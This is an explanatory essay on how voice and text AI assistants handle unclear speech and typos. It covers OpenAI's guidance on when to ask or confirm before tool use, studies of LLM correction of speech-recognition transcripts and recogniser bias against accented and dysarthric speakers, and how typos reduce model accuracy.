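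Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction predate today's chatbots. One of them advises a system that is unsure of the user's goals to either find out which goal the user has or scale back what it does. Scaling back is a useful alternative to acting or asking. If a user says "call Jo" and has numbers for both Joe and Joan, the phone can display the two names without dialling either. OpenAI's Spec includes a similar idea. A model asked to delete old promotional emails can offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover anything removed by mistake.

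### What OpenAI tells voice developers

OpenAI's prompting guide for gpt-realtime-2, a speech-to-speech model, is stricter about guessing. It advises developers to have the model act only on audio it understands with confidence. If the audio is unclear, the model should not infer missing words, call tools, or spend time reasoning about what the user might have said. It should ask the user to repeat the request, and phrase the question differently if it has to ask again.

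The ban on reasoning is surprising, since reasoning could help the model work out what the caller meant. One likely motive is speed, because callers hear silence while the model thinks. Another is that reasoning can make a guess more plausible without making it more accurate. For example, if the microphone didn't pick up the last three digits of an order number, the model can't work them out by reasoning.

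OpenAI's sample instructions define unclear audio broadly, to include speech that is noisy, ambiguous or partly cut off, and any case where the model is "unsure of the exact words". Followed literally, they would have the model stop a caller whenever it couldn't distinguish "a" from "the".

In the same guide, OpenAI warns that gpt-realtime-2 follows instructions more literally than its predecessors and may put the exact wording of a rule ahead of its purpose. If a developer writes "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything", the model may ask permission to check the status of an order. OpenAI recommends limiting such a rule to actions that change the user's data. This suggests that a sweeping rule about unclear audio could produce many needless questions. It doesn't imply that the model will take callers' slips literally, because the warning is about developers' instructions.

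Small changes to the wording in instructions can also help. In its advice for the earlier gpt-realtime-1.5, OpenAI reports that replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" improved how the model handled noisy input. This may be because some noises, such as a loud cough, are audible but unintelligible.

OpenAI treats background sound separately from unclear speech. When the model hears only background sound, such as a television or hold music, OpenAI wants it to use its waiting tool instead of asking a question. The sample instructions forbid "I didn't catch that", which is a sensible reply to a mumbled request but would annoy a user who hadn't spoken.

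The two sets of instructions overlap, however, because silence and noise are on both the list of things the model should ask about and the list of things it should ignore. The model therefore has to decide whether someone is addressing it before it decides whether it understood them, and both may be unclear when it picks up only part of a remark from across a kitchen.

A newer guide, OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, is less strict. It covers GPT-Live-1, which became available to developers in September 2026 (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The guide tells developers to have the model ask, not guess, when an *important* name, date or number is unclear, and to ask only about the unclear part, as in "Was the last letter B or D?" The instruction doesn't cover every doubtful word, and OpenAI suggests adding it only if tests show a need. The recommended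 question is also closer to how people ask, since they usually try to be as specific as they can.

### Reading back numbers

An exact value is a name, number, address or code that is wrong if even one character is wrong. Context helps little with these. "Lice" looks wrong in a request about the kitchen lights, but an incorrect order number looks as plausible as the correct one.

For gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI recommends a procedure for collecting exact values:

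1. Ask for one value at a time, after checking whether the user has already given it.
2. Convert the spoken form into characters only where the conversion is clear.
3. Read the result back and ask whether it is right, giving numbers digit by digit.
4. If the user corrects a digit, repeat the whole corrected value and ask again.
5. Only then use the value in a tool.

Reading a value back as an ordinary number can hide errors, because "fifteen" sounds like "fifty". Reading each digit separately, as "one, five" or "five, zero", avoids this confusion. Repeating the whole value after a correction protects against the model fixing the digit the caller mentioned but changing or dropping another.

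A spoken number can sometimes be converted to digits in more than one way. OpenAI's examples turn "one twenty three" into 123, but a caller could mean "one, twenty, three", or 1203. When more than one conversion is plausible, the model should ask which is right. If it misses the ambiguity, reading back "one, two, three" still gives the caller a chance to correct it.

OpenAI applies the same caution when a lookup fails. The model should read back the order number it used before asking for a different one, because it may have misheard the caller. Otherwise the caller might search for another number when the first was correct.

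### Which actions need a yes

OpenAI also gives developers a table of when a voice model should confirm before using a tool. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of tool | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk lookup | Go ahead if the request is clear and complete | Find the shop's opening hours |
| Lookup that needs an exact value | Confirm the value first | Find order 83521 |
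| Message that other people will see | Show a draft or summary before sending | Text a colleague |
| Change to an account | Confirm first | Update a delivery address |
| Purchase, payment or cancellation | Confirm the amount, the target and the consequence | Cancel a hotel booking |
| Irreversible or high-impact action | Get explicit confirmation and, where appropriate, offer to escalate | Permanently close an account |

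The caution in the second row is useful even though looking something up doesn't change anything. A single wrong digit can bring up someone else's account, and the model might then read that person's details to the caller.

A good confirmation states specifically what the model is about to do. In OpenAI's example, a caller asks to pay off the remaining balance, and the model states the amount, $248.16, and the card it will charge before asking whether to proceed. Asking only "Shall I go ahead?" would be much less useful, because the caller would be agreeing without knowing how the model had interpreted the request.

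The advice for gpt-realtime-1.5 includes a sample instruction with the opposite effect. It tells the model to "be proactive" and not to ask for any confirmation before using a tool. OpenAI offers it as a fix for agents that keep asking permission to do obvious things, so developers evidently run into this problem. But the instruction makes no exception for payments, so a developer who copied it into a billing agent would remove the protection that the table is meant to provide.

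With GPT-Live, OpenAI makes the developer's application responsible for checking that the user has given any required confirmation before an action goes ahead. This is safer than relying on the model's judgment alone, because the application can block a card charge until it has recorded a yes, even if the model is confident that the caller wants it. The wording of the confirmation still matters, because the application can't check whether the caller understood the question.

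### Do the text and voice rules conflict?

Developers mostly agree that a model should check with the user first when a mistake would be serious. OpenAI, for example, wants both a chat assistant and a phone agent to check before doing something the user may not have meant, especially if it would be hard to undo.

The Model Spec and the gpt-realtime-2 instructions conflict on harmless questions. Suppose someone asks "What's the weather like in Oslo tomorrow?" and coughs over "weather". The Model Spec's reasoning implies that the assistant should give the forecast, because the person almost certainly wants it and a mistake would waste only a few seconds. Under the gpt-realtime-2 instructions, the assistant should ask the person to repeat the question, which is a worse response in this case.

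One possible defence of the stricter rule is that unclear audio has lost information, whereas typed text has not. A model reading "flights form Oslo" has every character the user typed and can see how close "form" is to "from", but a model that hears "Check order three one-" can't work out the remaining digits. However, lost information doesn't always matter, as OpenAI's image and video examples in the Spec show. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name of the medication and not guess that it is ibuprofen. If the user asks for a nearby Italian restaurant while the video is blurry, the model should just recommend restaurants. Under the Spec, then, a model shouldn't guess at lost information that the answer depends on, and it shouldn't mention lost information that makes no difference. The GPT-Live advice on important names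 and numbers fits this principle, but the broad rule for gpt-realtime-2 does not.

The distinction between text and audio also fails in a cascade, where the language model reads only a transcript and so can't follow an instruction about unclear audio. The Spec covers one such cascade, which OpenAI calls "standard" voice mode. A system message indicates when this mode is in use, which could be a reason for the model to treat odd words as more likely to be errors. But the Spec's advice on voice deals with topics such as accents, reply length, interruptions and microphone tests, and doesn't mention recognition errors.

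The difference may also exist because assumptions are easier to correct in text. In a chat, "I'm assuming you mean Rochester, New York" stays on the screen until the user reads it. On the phone, the caller has to notice the assumption as it is spoken and interrupt. Asking aloud is also quick, as the study of 12 languages found for conversations between people. These are reasons to ask a little more often in speech, but not to ban guessing.

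The most convincing explanation is that OpenAI had different jobs in mind for each document. The voice guide is full of order numbers, account changes and card payments, while many of the Spec's examples are requests for information. But callers also ask phone agents about opening hours, and chat assistants also send emails. The action the assistant is about to take therefore seems a better guide than whether the user typed or spoke.

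The Spec allows developers to use the stricter voice instructions, because OpenAI classes its section on uncertainty as a guideline, its lowest level of authority, and developers may override guidelines. A company that runs a pharmacy phone line could reasonably tell its model never to guess. With the same instruction, a kitchen assistant would ask for clarification so often that people would soon set timers by hand.

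### How sure is sure enough?

None of these companies specifies how confident a model should be before it acts. OpenAI refers to understanding "with confidence" and to mistakes that would be too serious. Anthropic uses the word "genuine" to distinguish ambiguity that warrants a question from ambiguity that doesn't, and Microsoft's guideline applies when the system is in doubt. A single number wouldn't work anyway, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause. Developers can calculate a threshold when they know both.

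OpenAI comes closest to a scale when it ranks the possible answers to a question the model is unsure about. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't settle when to guess, because it doesn't specify how much better or worse each outcome is than no answer. With the kitchen timer, guessing "fifteen" had a 57% chance of being better than no answer and a 43% chance of being worse.

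All the instructions also depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. If a speech recogniser drops "not" and leaves a fluent sentence behind, a model can follow every rule about uncertainty and still book a train the user didn't want. Confirming before high-stakes actions is more dependable than asking when uncertain, because the model doesn't have to detect the error. This is a good reason to base confirmation on the kind of action, as OpenAI's table does, and to use the model's uncertainty only to prompt extra questions.

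It is also unclear what a model should do when asking the user to clarify doesn't work. OpenAI's rule for unclear audio stops the model from repeating the same question, but it doesn't provide a next step if the second reply is no clearer. A caller on a bad line can try again later, but someone with a speech impairment may get the same result every time and could never get help from a model that doesn't guess.

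## Do language models correct misheard speech or make it worse?

If a language model could fix the transcript first, a caller whom the recogniser keeps mishearing would have to repeat less. Developers call this error correction, and they can add it to a cascade without changing the recogniser. In published experiments, it has removed more than two-thirds of the errors from some sets of transcripts and nearly doubled the errors in others.

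An assistant that answers directly from a transcript has to work out what the speaker meant, much as a transcript corrector does, but it never writes out the corrected sentence, so its mistakes are hard to count. Researchers can compare a corrector's output with what the speaker really said, which makes it useful evidence about how well models interpret garbled words. However, correctors usually get single sentences, while an assistant can also use the rest of the conversation.

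### How error correction works

The speech recogniser produces a ranked list of candidate transcripts. The developer puts one or more of them into a prompt, best first, and tells a language model to correct any errors. The model writes a single transcript, which the rest of the system uses in place of the recogniser's first choice.

*ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a speech recogniser produced three candidates, "he grasped the little passing", "he grasped the little parcel" and "he grasped the little puzzle". ChatGPT answered "parcel". "Passing" makes no sense in the sentence, and the recogniser had ranked "parcel" above "puzzle".

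A program that re-ranks a speech recogniser's guesses can only choose among them, but a language model used as a corrector can also write something that isn't on the list. In one recording about China's petrochemical industry, a recogniser produced "xinnepec" and "xinepec", and GPT-3.5 correctly wrote "Sinopec", a Chinese oil company. This also lets a corrector write things the speaker never said. Peyghan and colleagues compare five ways of improving a recogniser's output and rate correction the least robust.

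Ma and colleagues describe two ways to limit this freedom. Developers can make the model pick a candidate by number, or let it write freely and then use the candidate closest to its answer. Either way, the result has to be one of the candidates, which rules out invented sentences as well as "Sinopec".

### What training adds

The Sinopec example comes from *HyPoradise* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early large-scale test of error correction. It pairs more than 334,000 sets of five candidate transcripts with what the speakers actually said. The lower-ranked candidates contained a good deal of useful information. On audiobook recordings, the second candidate was more accurate than the first in 14% of cases. When the first had a word wrong, the second had it right 34% of the time.

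Chen and colleagues then trained language models to turn the five candidates into one correct transcript. These are the word error rates for LLaMA, an open model from Meta, with a small set of added weights trained separately for each kind of speech:

| Kind of speech | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Airline queries | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Business news, read aloud | 4.5% | 2.2% |
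| Speech in noisy places | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Accented English | 14.8% | 11.0% |
| Phone conversations | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 21.4% | 19.2% |

On business news, a re-ranker that always picked the best of the five candidates would have had an error rate of 4.1%. The corrector did better because it could combine words from several candidates and add some of its own.

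The gains were largest on airline queries, which tend to resemble one another, and smallest on the two kinds of free conversation. When Chen and colleagues retrained all of LLaMA's weights, correction made the transcripts of both kinds of conversation worse. The result for African American speakers is uncertain because the test used only 100 recordings and the corrector had fewer than 2,000 training examples.

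Without training, LLaMA did not improve the transcripts. Its error rate on noisy speech was about 11.5%, slightly higher than that of the uncorrected transcripts, and its results varied widely on several other test sets. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, made small gains with only a prompt and the five candidate transcripts, and larger gains when the prompt included ten worked examples.

The noisy-channel formula helps explain why training matters so much. A language model can estimate well what people are likely to say. But as Ma and colleagues point out, an untrained one has no information about how this particular recogniser goes wrong, and it has no access to the recording. Training on thousands of the recogniser's mistakes helps supply the missing information about its errors.

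Giving the model several candidate transcripts makes up for some of the missing audio. A word that appears in all five is probably right, and where they differ, the recogniser was unsure. With a single transcript, every word looks equally doubtful, so a model told to correct errors can only look for words that seem unlikely. Ma and colleagues warn that ChatGPT may do more harm than good when it gets just one candidate.

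### Correcting or remembering?

A model might also seem good at correction because it was trained on the test sentences. Researchers often test on audiobooks, talks and Wikipedia sentences, all of which are likely to be in a language model's training data. A model that has memorised a line from a famous novel can correct a garbled version of it, but that won't help with everyday speech such as a dictated shopping list.

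In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can correct speech recognition errors in West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. Little Frisian text exists online, so a model could easily have seen all of a public test set. Hao and colleagues compared a public collection of recordings with a new one, for which four Frisian speakers read 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic edition and 100 sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study.

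GPT-5.1, given five candidate transcripts and a few examples but no special training, cut the error rate from 13.5% to 8.9% on the public recordings and from 21.1% to 13.8% on the new ones. Both are reductions of about a third, so memorised sentences can't be the main explanation. GPT-5.1 seems able to correct Frisian sentences that weren't in its training data. However, all four speakers were men recorded in a soundproofed room, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 would correct transcripts of Frisian phone calls.

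This result is impressive for an untrained corrector, and it suggests that stronger language models need less training than LLaMA did in 2023. But GPT-5.1 still introduced 422 errors on the public recordings while fixing 1,751. It was least reliable with extra words, which it sometimes removed correctly and sometimes added itself.

Caution also limited the improvement. When GPT-5.1 could only pick one of the five candidates, the error rate on the public recordings was 12.1%, and most of the gain was lost. Qwen3, a smaller open model that Hao and colleagues trained for the task, left 97.3% of the public sentences unchanged, so it introduced few errors and corrected few.

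### Words fixed and words broken

Over-correction means changing words that were already right. An overall error rate hides it, because a corrector that fixes thirty words and breaks twenty gets the same score as one that fixes ten and leaves everything else alone. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, count the two separately. If $F$ is the number of words fixed, $B$ the number broken, $I$ the number of extra words in a transcript and $N$ the number of words the speaker said, then:

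$$\text{WER}_{\text{before}} - \text{WER}_{\text{after}} = \frac{F - B + (I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}})}{N}$$

Kudryavtsev and colleagues used this to find out what changes when a corrector has access to the recording. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025 that accepts audio. They gave it one transcript at a time, either its own first attempt at the recording or the output of a separate recogniser. Gemini corrected each transcript once without the audio and once with it. In a fifth condition, Gemini transcribed the audio again without a transcript.

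The recordings were synthetic Russian speech on scientific subjects, Russian audiobooks, and English medical dictation. This table gives the share of perfectly correct transcripts that had at least one error after "correction":

| Transcript and recording | Without audio | With audio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's own draft, synthetic Russian | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini's own draft, Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
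| Gemini's own draft, medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Separate recogniser, synthetic Russian | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Separate recogniser, Russian audiobooks | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Separate recogniser, medical dictation | 13.8% | 6.9% |

When Gemini revised its own draft transcripts without listening to the audio again, it added errors to between 13% and 32% of the ones that were already correct. When it revised them with the audio, it added errors to between 1% and 3%. These percentages are rough because some of the errors were only differences in spelling, and there were few perfect transcripts of the audiobooks and medical dictation.

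In one case the speaker dictated "loss of hair" and the draft transcribed it correctly. Without the audio, Gemini changed it to "loss of hearing". A doctor might dictate either phrase, so anyone who read only the corrected transcript would have no reason to doubt it. When Gemini had the audio, it left the phrase unchanged.

The overall error rate on medical dictation did not reflect this. Correcting the drafts lowered it by 0.88 percentage points without the audio and 0.79 with it, a difference too small to mean anything. The version without audio removed about a quarter of the extra words in the drafts, which offset the errors it introduced elsewhere. Many of the extra words were only halves of terms that the official transcript wrote as one, such as "post operative". The version with audio kept those and also added some of the "uh"s in the recording. In the overall error rate, spelling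 fixes therefore made up for mistakes such as changing a symptom.

Whether audio helped Gemini fix errors depended on where the transcript came from. Gemini fixed slightly fewer words in its own drafts when it had the audio, perhaps because it had already processed the recording and the audio added nothing new. It fixed more words in the separate recogniser's transcripts. On medical dictation, the share of all spoken words that it fixed rose from 2.06% to 3.31%. For example, the recogniser had turned "seizure" into "see you soon", which is good English but makes no sense as a medical finding, and Gemini restored "seizure" when it had the audio.

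The comparison between Gemini with and without audio isn't quite fair, because the prompts also differed. Without audio, Gemini was instructed not to add or delete words when correcting the recogniser, so it couldn't have turned three words into one. With audio, it was encouraged to rely on the recording. Some of the extra fixes may therefore come from the prompt. The finding that Gemini made more transcripts worse without audio is more reliable, because it did so even though those prompts were more cautious.

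Giving Gemini the audio sometimes made its corrections worse. One speaker dictated "Forxiga", the brand name of a diabetes drug, and the draft had "forxa". Gemini corrected the name from general knowledge when it had only the text, but left the mistake in when it also had the audio. In another case the audio helped. The recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal, and Gemini got the name right with the audio but changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid, without it. The formula scores "oxyconosol" and "oxycontin" the same because each is one wrong word, even though a pharmacist would have stopped to check the nonsense word.

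Without audio, the open model Voxtral made few edits and improved at most 3.8% of its faulty drafts, compared with about a quarter for Gemini. With audio, Voxtral fixed more words in every comparison, but it did less damage in some and more in others. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that audio reduces editing in models that edit too much and increases it in models that edit too little, though they call this a hypothesis because it rests on two models. GPT Audio, an OpenAI model they tested only with audio and the recogniser's transcript, raised the error rate by more than eight points on two of the three sets of recordings. Access to audio therefore doesn't guarantee better transcripts, and a developer would have to count how many transcripts the model in use breaks.

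### What confidence scores can do

A corrector without access to the recording might still do better if it were given the recogniser's confidence in each word. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* with speakers who have dysarthria, which is slurred, slow or uneven speech caused by neurological damage. They trained a version of LLaMA on 130,000 pairs of transcripts from people with Parkinson's disease and put a confidence score after each word. In their example, the recogniser outputs "how" (1.00), "many" (0.85) and "rafelles" (0.61), and the correct transcript is "how many refills".

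For comparison, a second corrector had the same training but no scores. On TORGO, a separate set of recordings from people with other conditions, including cerebral palsy, the recogniser's error rate was 10.83% before correction. The corrector without scores raised it to 20.01%, while the one with scores lowered it slightly to 10.58%.

In one recording, the recogniser correctly transcribed "Cub bear teased his papa" and gave "teased" a score of 0.99. The corrector without scores changed "teased" to "asked", while the one with scores kept it. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the corrector without scores defaulted to the more common word, because forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training data and forms of "tease" only 7 times.

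They also divided each set of sentences at its average confidence and checked how often the corrector with scores helped or harmed:

| Speech | Recogniser's confidence | Tried to correct | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared material (Parkinson's) | Low | 74.7% | 63.8% | 4.9% |
| Shared material (Parkinson's) | High | 20.3% | 17.5% | 1.7% |
| Speakers' own commands and free speech (Parkinson's) | Low | 53.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
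| Speakers' own commands and free speech (Parkinson's) | High | 18.5% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| TORGO | Low | 30.9% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| TORGO | High | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The corrector left sentences with high confidence scores alone much more often, as intended. But the changes it did make were not much more likely to be good in the low-confidence group. On people's own commands and free speech, its changes helped about twice as often as they harmed in both groups. The scores seem to have guided when the model edited without making its edits much better.

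On shared material, the error rate fell from 15.64% to around 5%, but this probably overstates the improvement. Many participants read the same sentences, so the corrector had likely been trained on the test sentences, as read by other people. The Frisian study had a similar memory problem. On people's own commands and free speech, which are closer to how someone would talk to an assistant, the error rate fell only from 9.94% to 9.47%.

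A developer also can't apply a confidence cut-off from one kind of speech to another. The low-confidence sentences in TORGO scored 0.954 on average, almost the same as the high-confidence sentences in the shared material.

### Who gets misheard most

Error correction often helps least for the speakers who need it most, those whom recognisers transcribe least accurately. In the best-known study of who these speakers are, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial recognisers on Black and white Americans. The systems came from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026). The recognisers made roughly twice as many errors for the Black speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in wording could not explain it. Koenecke and colleagues traced it mainly to the part of the recogniser that processes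 sound.

Recognisers have improved a great deal since those systems, but the gaps between groups of speakers have been slower to close. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers against southern English ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English against Americans reading from *The Little Prince*.

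The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, recorded in Britain and Ireland, it widened again with each of the last four releases. New systems were sometimes far worse than older ones for particular accents. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's 2023 MMS recogniser had an error rate 65 points higher on one set of English sentences than the previous system in the study, a version of OpenAI's Whisper. MMS was built to cover many languages, and its developers didn't test it on a range of English accents, so they may not have known about the problem.

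Choosing the accent with the worst results in each set makes the gaps look as large as possible, and the study includes nothing released in 2026. It is still strong evidence against waiting for bigger models to solve the problem.

Mojarad and Tang (2026) looked for the causes in more detail in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. They ran five openly available recognisers on 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 African American speakers and examined two features of the dialect. One is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". The other, which many other English speakers share, is shortening a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes'".

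Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate across the whole stretch of speech, while shortened consonants mainly caused errors in the words that contained them. When both occurred, their effects added up but did not seem to amplify each other. Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the effects of the two features did not reliably shrink.

The recognisers were small or fairly old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how today's commercial products perform. The result for consonants is also less certain than the other, because software identified the shortened consonants and its labels matched poorly with those of one of the two people who checked it. When a recogniser writes "she is happy" for "she happy", the scoring counts the extra word as an error even though the meaning is the same. That word wouldn't stop an assistant from acting on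 the transcript, but it would misquote the speaker in a court record or an interview transcript.

Speech disorders cause larger problems. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 systems on speech from people with dysarthria. The best, used as released, got 13.4% of words wrong. Averages are misleading here too, because errors rose sharply with the severity of the disorder, especially for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

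Correction can widen these differences while lowering the average error rate. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, describes an experiment on conversations between children and adults in which a language model removed errors from the transcripts of both groups' speech, but more from the adults'. *Large Language Models based ASR Error Correction for Child Conversations* (2025) found that the gains disappeared once researchers had trained Whisper, the recogniser, on that kind of speech. The survey also cites two studies in which correction reduced mistakes in medical terms for speakers with foreign accents, so correction doesn't always favour people whom speech systems already serve well.

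### The pull towards typical sentences

A system that applies the same noisy-channel formula to everyone can still serve some people worse, because the less clearly it makes out someone's speech, the more its answer depends on what people usually say.

Take the bear cub again. In the corrector's training data, "ask" was about 61 times as common as "tease". Suppose a recogniser uses that ratio as its prior, which is crude because it ignores the rest of the sentence. Suppose also that when a typical speaker says "teased", the sound fits that word 100 times as well as it fits "asked". For a speaker with dysarthria, whose speech is unlike the recordings the recogniser learned from, it fits only 10 times as well. These two figures are invented. The probability of "teased" is then:

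$$\text{typical speaker: } \frac{100}{100 + 61} \approx 62\% \qquad \text{speaker with dysarthria: } \frac{10}{10 + 61} \approx 14\%$$

Two people said the same word, but the system wrote "teased" for one and "asked" for the other. This fits what Koenecke and colleagues found with identical phrases. Identical words have the same prior probability, so the difference has to come from how well the recogniser handles the sound.

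People who also phrase things unusually face a second disadvantage, because language models rate their sentences as less likely to begin with. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open language models on written text and found that they favoured standard English continuations even when all the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly. A person would expect the dialect to continue, but these models adjusted too little to the context. A speech corrector with the same bias would tend to standardise a speaker's words even after plenty of evidence of how they talk.

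The same pull affects rare words. On the synthetic Russian recordings, Gemini's drafts got 69.0% of the specialist terms right, but this fell to 66.1% after Gemini corrected them without the audio. This can affect a scientist dictating notes in a standard accent, or a family that uses an unusual word for a food, such as "spizzles".

But language models don't have to make recognition less fair. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared recognisers with different amounts of language modelling built in and found that those using a large language model to write the transcript did not increase racial gaps. On Indian-accented speech, they also added far fewer unspoken words than Whisper did. Unlike a corrector at the end of a cascade, these systems receive the audio, so the sound can constrain what the language model predicts.

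If the main problem is weak evidence from the sound, improving how the recogniser processes sound should help more than improving how it models language. Some evidence supports this. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja (2025) adapted Whisper to speakers with dysarthria and got the best results by retraining only the part that processes sound. The average error rate fell from 71% to 32%. When the model had already been trained on other people with dysarthria, each new speaker had to record less than half as much speech.

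Telling the model about the speaker's condition did not work nearly as well. Moure and colleagues gave ten models written details of each speaker's diagnosis and speech, which mostly made no difference or increased errors. In the two models they checked more closely, describing the wrong person did no more harm than describing the right one, which suggests that the models weren't using the details at all. Training one of those two models on recordings of dysarthric speech cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%, with or without the description. A line in a system prompt asking for patience with a user's speech is therefore unlikely to help much by itself.

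Asking such a user to repeat the request may not help much either. In the kitchen timer example, a second hearing was valuable because it was independent of the first, but a recogniser that has never learned how someone pronounces "teased" may well write "asked" every time.

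## What do models do with misspelt and invented words?

Typing a request avoids the speech recogniser's mistakes but adds typos. People can read "best expkains why the ice melted" almost without slowing down. Language models usually understand typos too, but they get more answers wrong when a question contains them, even if the meaning is clear. Invented words are a more serious problem, because models often explain them as if they were real.

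### How a typo reaches the model

Language models process text as tokens rather than letter by letter. Software splits the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary that includes most common words whole. "Problem" is probably a single token. "Porblem" isn't in the vocabulary, so the software builds it from fragments, perhaps "por", "ble" and "m", which rarely appear in that order in the model's training data.

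Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how much typos affect models on four standard tests of reading comprehension, everyday physics, continuing a passage, and school maths. In some versions of the questions they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and in others they swapped two adjacent letters. They put one such typo in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words. For comparison, they also added fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a question but leave its words intact.

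The fillers did almost no harm, but the typos did a lot. This table gives average accuracy across the four tests with one word in ten damaged:

| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on high | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
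| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, was the most accurate on clean questions, but typos reduced its accuracy about as much as GPT-4o's, which is two years older. Typos reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned before answering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. The size of this effect is uncertain, because they gave the OpenAI models only 100 questions from each test. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored three points higher on one test when the letters were swapped. Still, these results are good evidence that reasoning doesn't stop typos from reducing accuracy.

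### Diverted attention and damaged numbers

When a model processes a token, it gives some earlier tokens more weight than others, which is called attention. Zhu and colleagues found that fragments of misspelt words receive a disproportionate share of it. In one maths problem, typos increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention. The model answered 4, a number it had copied from the question, instead of 14.

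Diverted attention doesn't fully explain the lost accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, typos diverted less attention in maths problems than in reading questions but reduced accuracy far more. Zhu and colleagues also gave four models the attention pattern from the correctly spelt question while leaving the typos in place. Three of them did significantly worse, presumably because attending to the right word doesn't help if the word is still misspelt. Restoring both the attention and the words recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models.

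The biggest factor in the maths problems was whether a swap hit a number. Of the questions they had answered correctly without typos, the models got 77% wrong when a number was damaged and 33% wrong when no number was. A reader can often work out a damaged word from the rest of the sentence, but a damaged number is harder to recover because it usually appears only once.

This also makes the maths results look worse than they should. If a swap turns 15 into 51, the question shows no sign of a mistake, and a careful person's answer would be marked wrong too. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from damage that nobody could undo, not from a failure to understand bad spelling.

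Zhao, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) by leaving numbers unchanged. They wrote a program that imitates typing slips in 12 languages, using each language's keyboard layout. It can replace, add, drop or swap letters, but it swaps only letters that a trained typist would type with different hands. English speakers judged 10 of its 15 sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard layout.

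Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models. Typos in 10% of words cut the Qwen models' average score on a reading test from just over 50% to about 45%, but hardly affected their judgments about whether one sentence followed from another. The largest drop was in maths, where typos in 70% of words cut the Qwen models' average from about 40% to about 27%, a loss of roughly a third. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, where swaps could change numbers, Qwen3.5-9B lost a third of its maths score with only 10% of words damaged. This comparison is rough because the models, languages and questions differ, but it suggests that damaged numbers cause much of the harm.

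Models also did better with the realistic typos than with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training text contains many real typing mistakes. If so, tests with artificial typos may somewhat overstate the trouble real users have. Training models to follow instructions improved their scores on clean text but may have made them more sensitive to typos.

### Why not correct the spelling first?

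If a typo hurts accuracy by breaking up a familiar word, restoring the word should help, and it does when the correction is right. When Zhu and colleagues restored the original tokens, accuracy necessarily returned to normal because the model was then reading the original question, but a real system has to guess what the original was.

An ordinary spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors on reading questions, but it lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped, because it sometimes chose the wrong dictionary word. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to repair the text before answering cut its accuracy on reading questions from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question was about. Language models over-correct speech transcripts in the same way.

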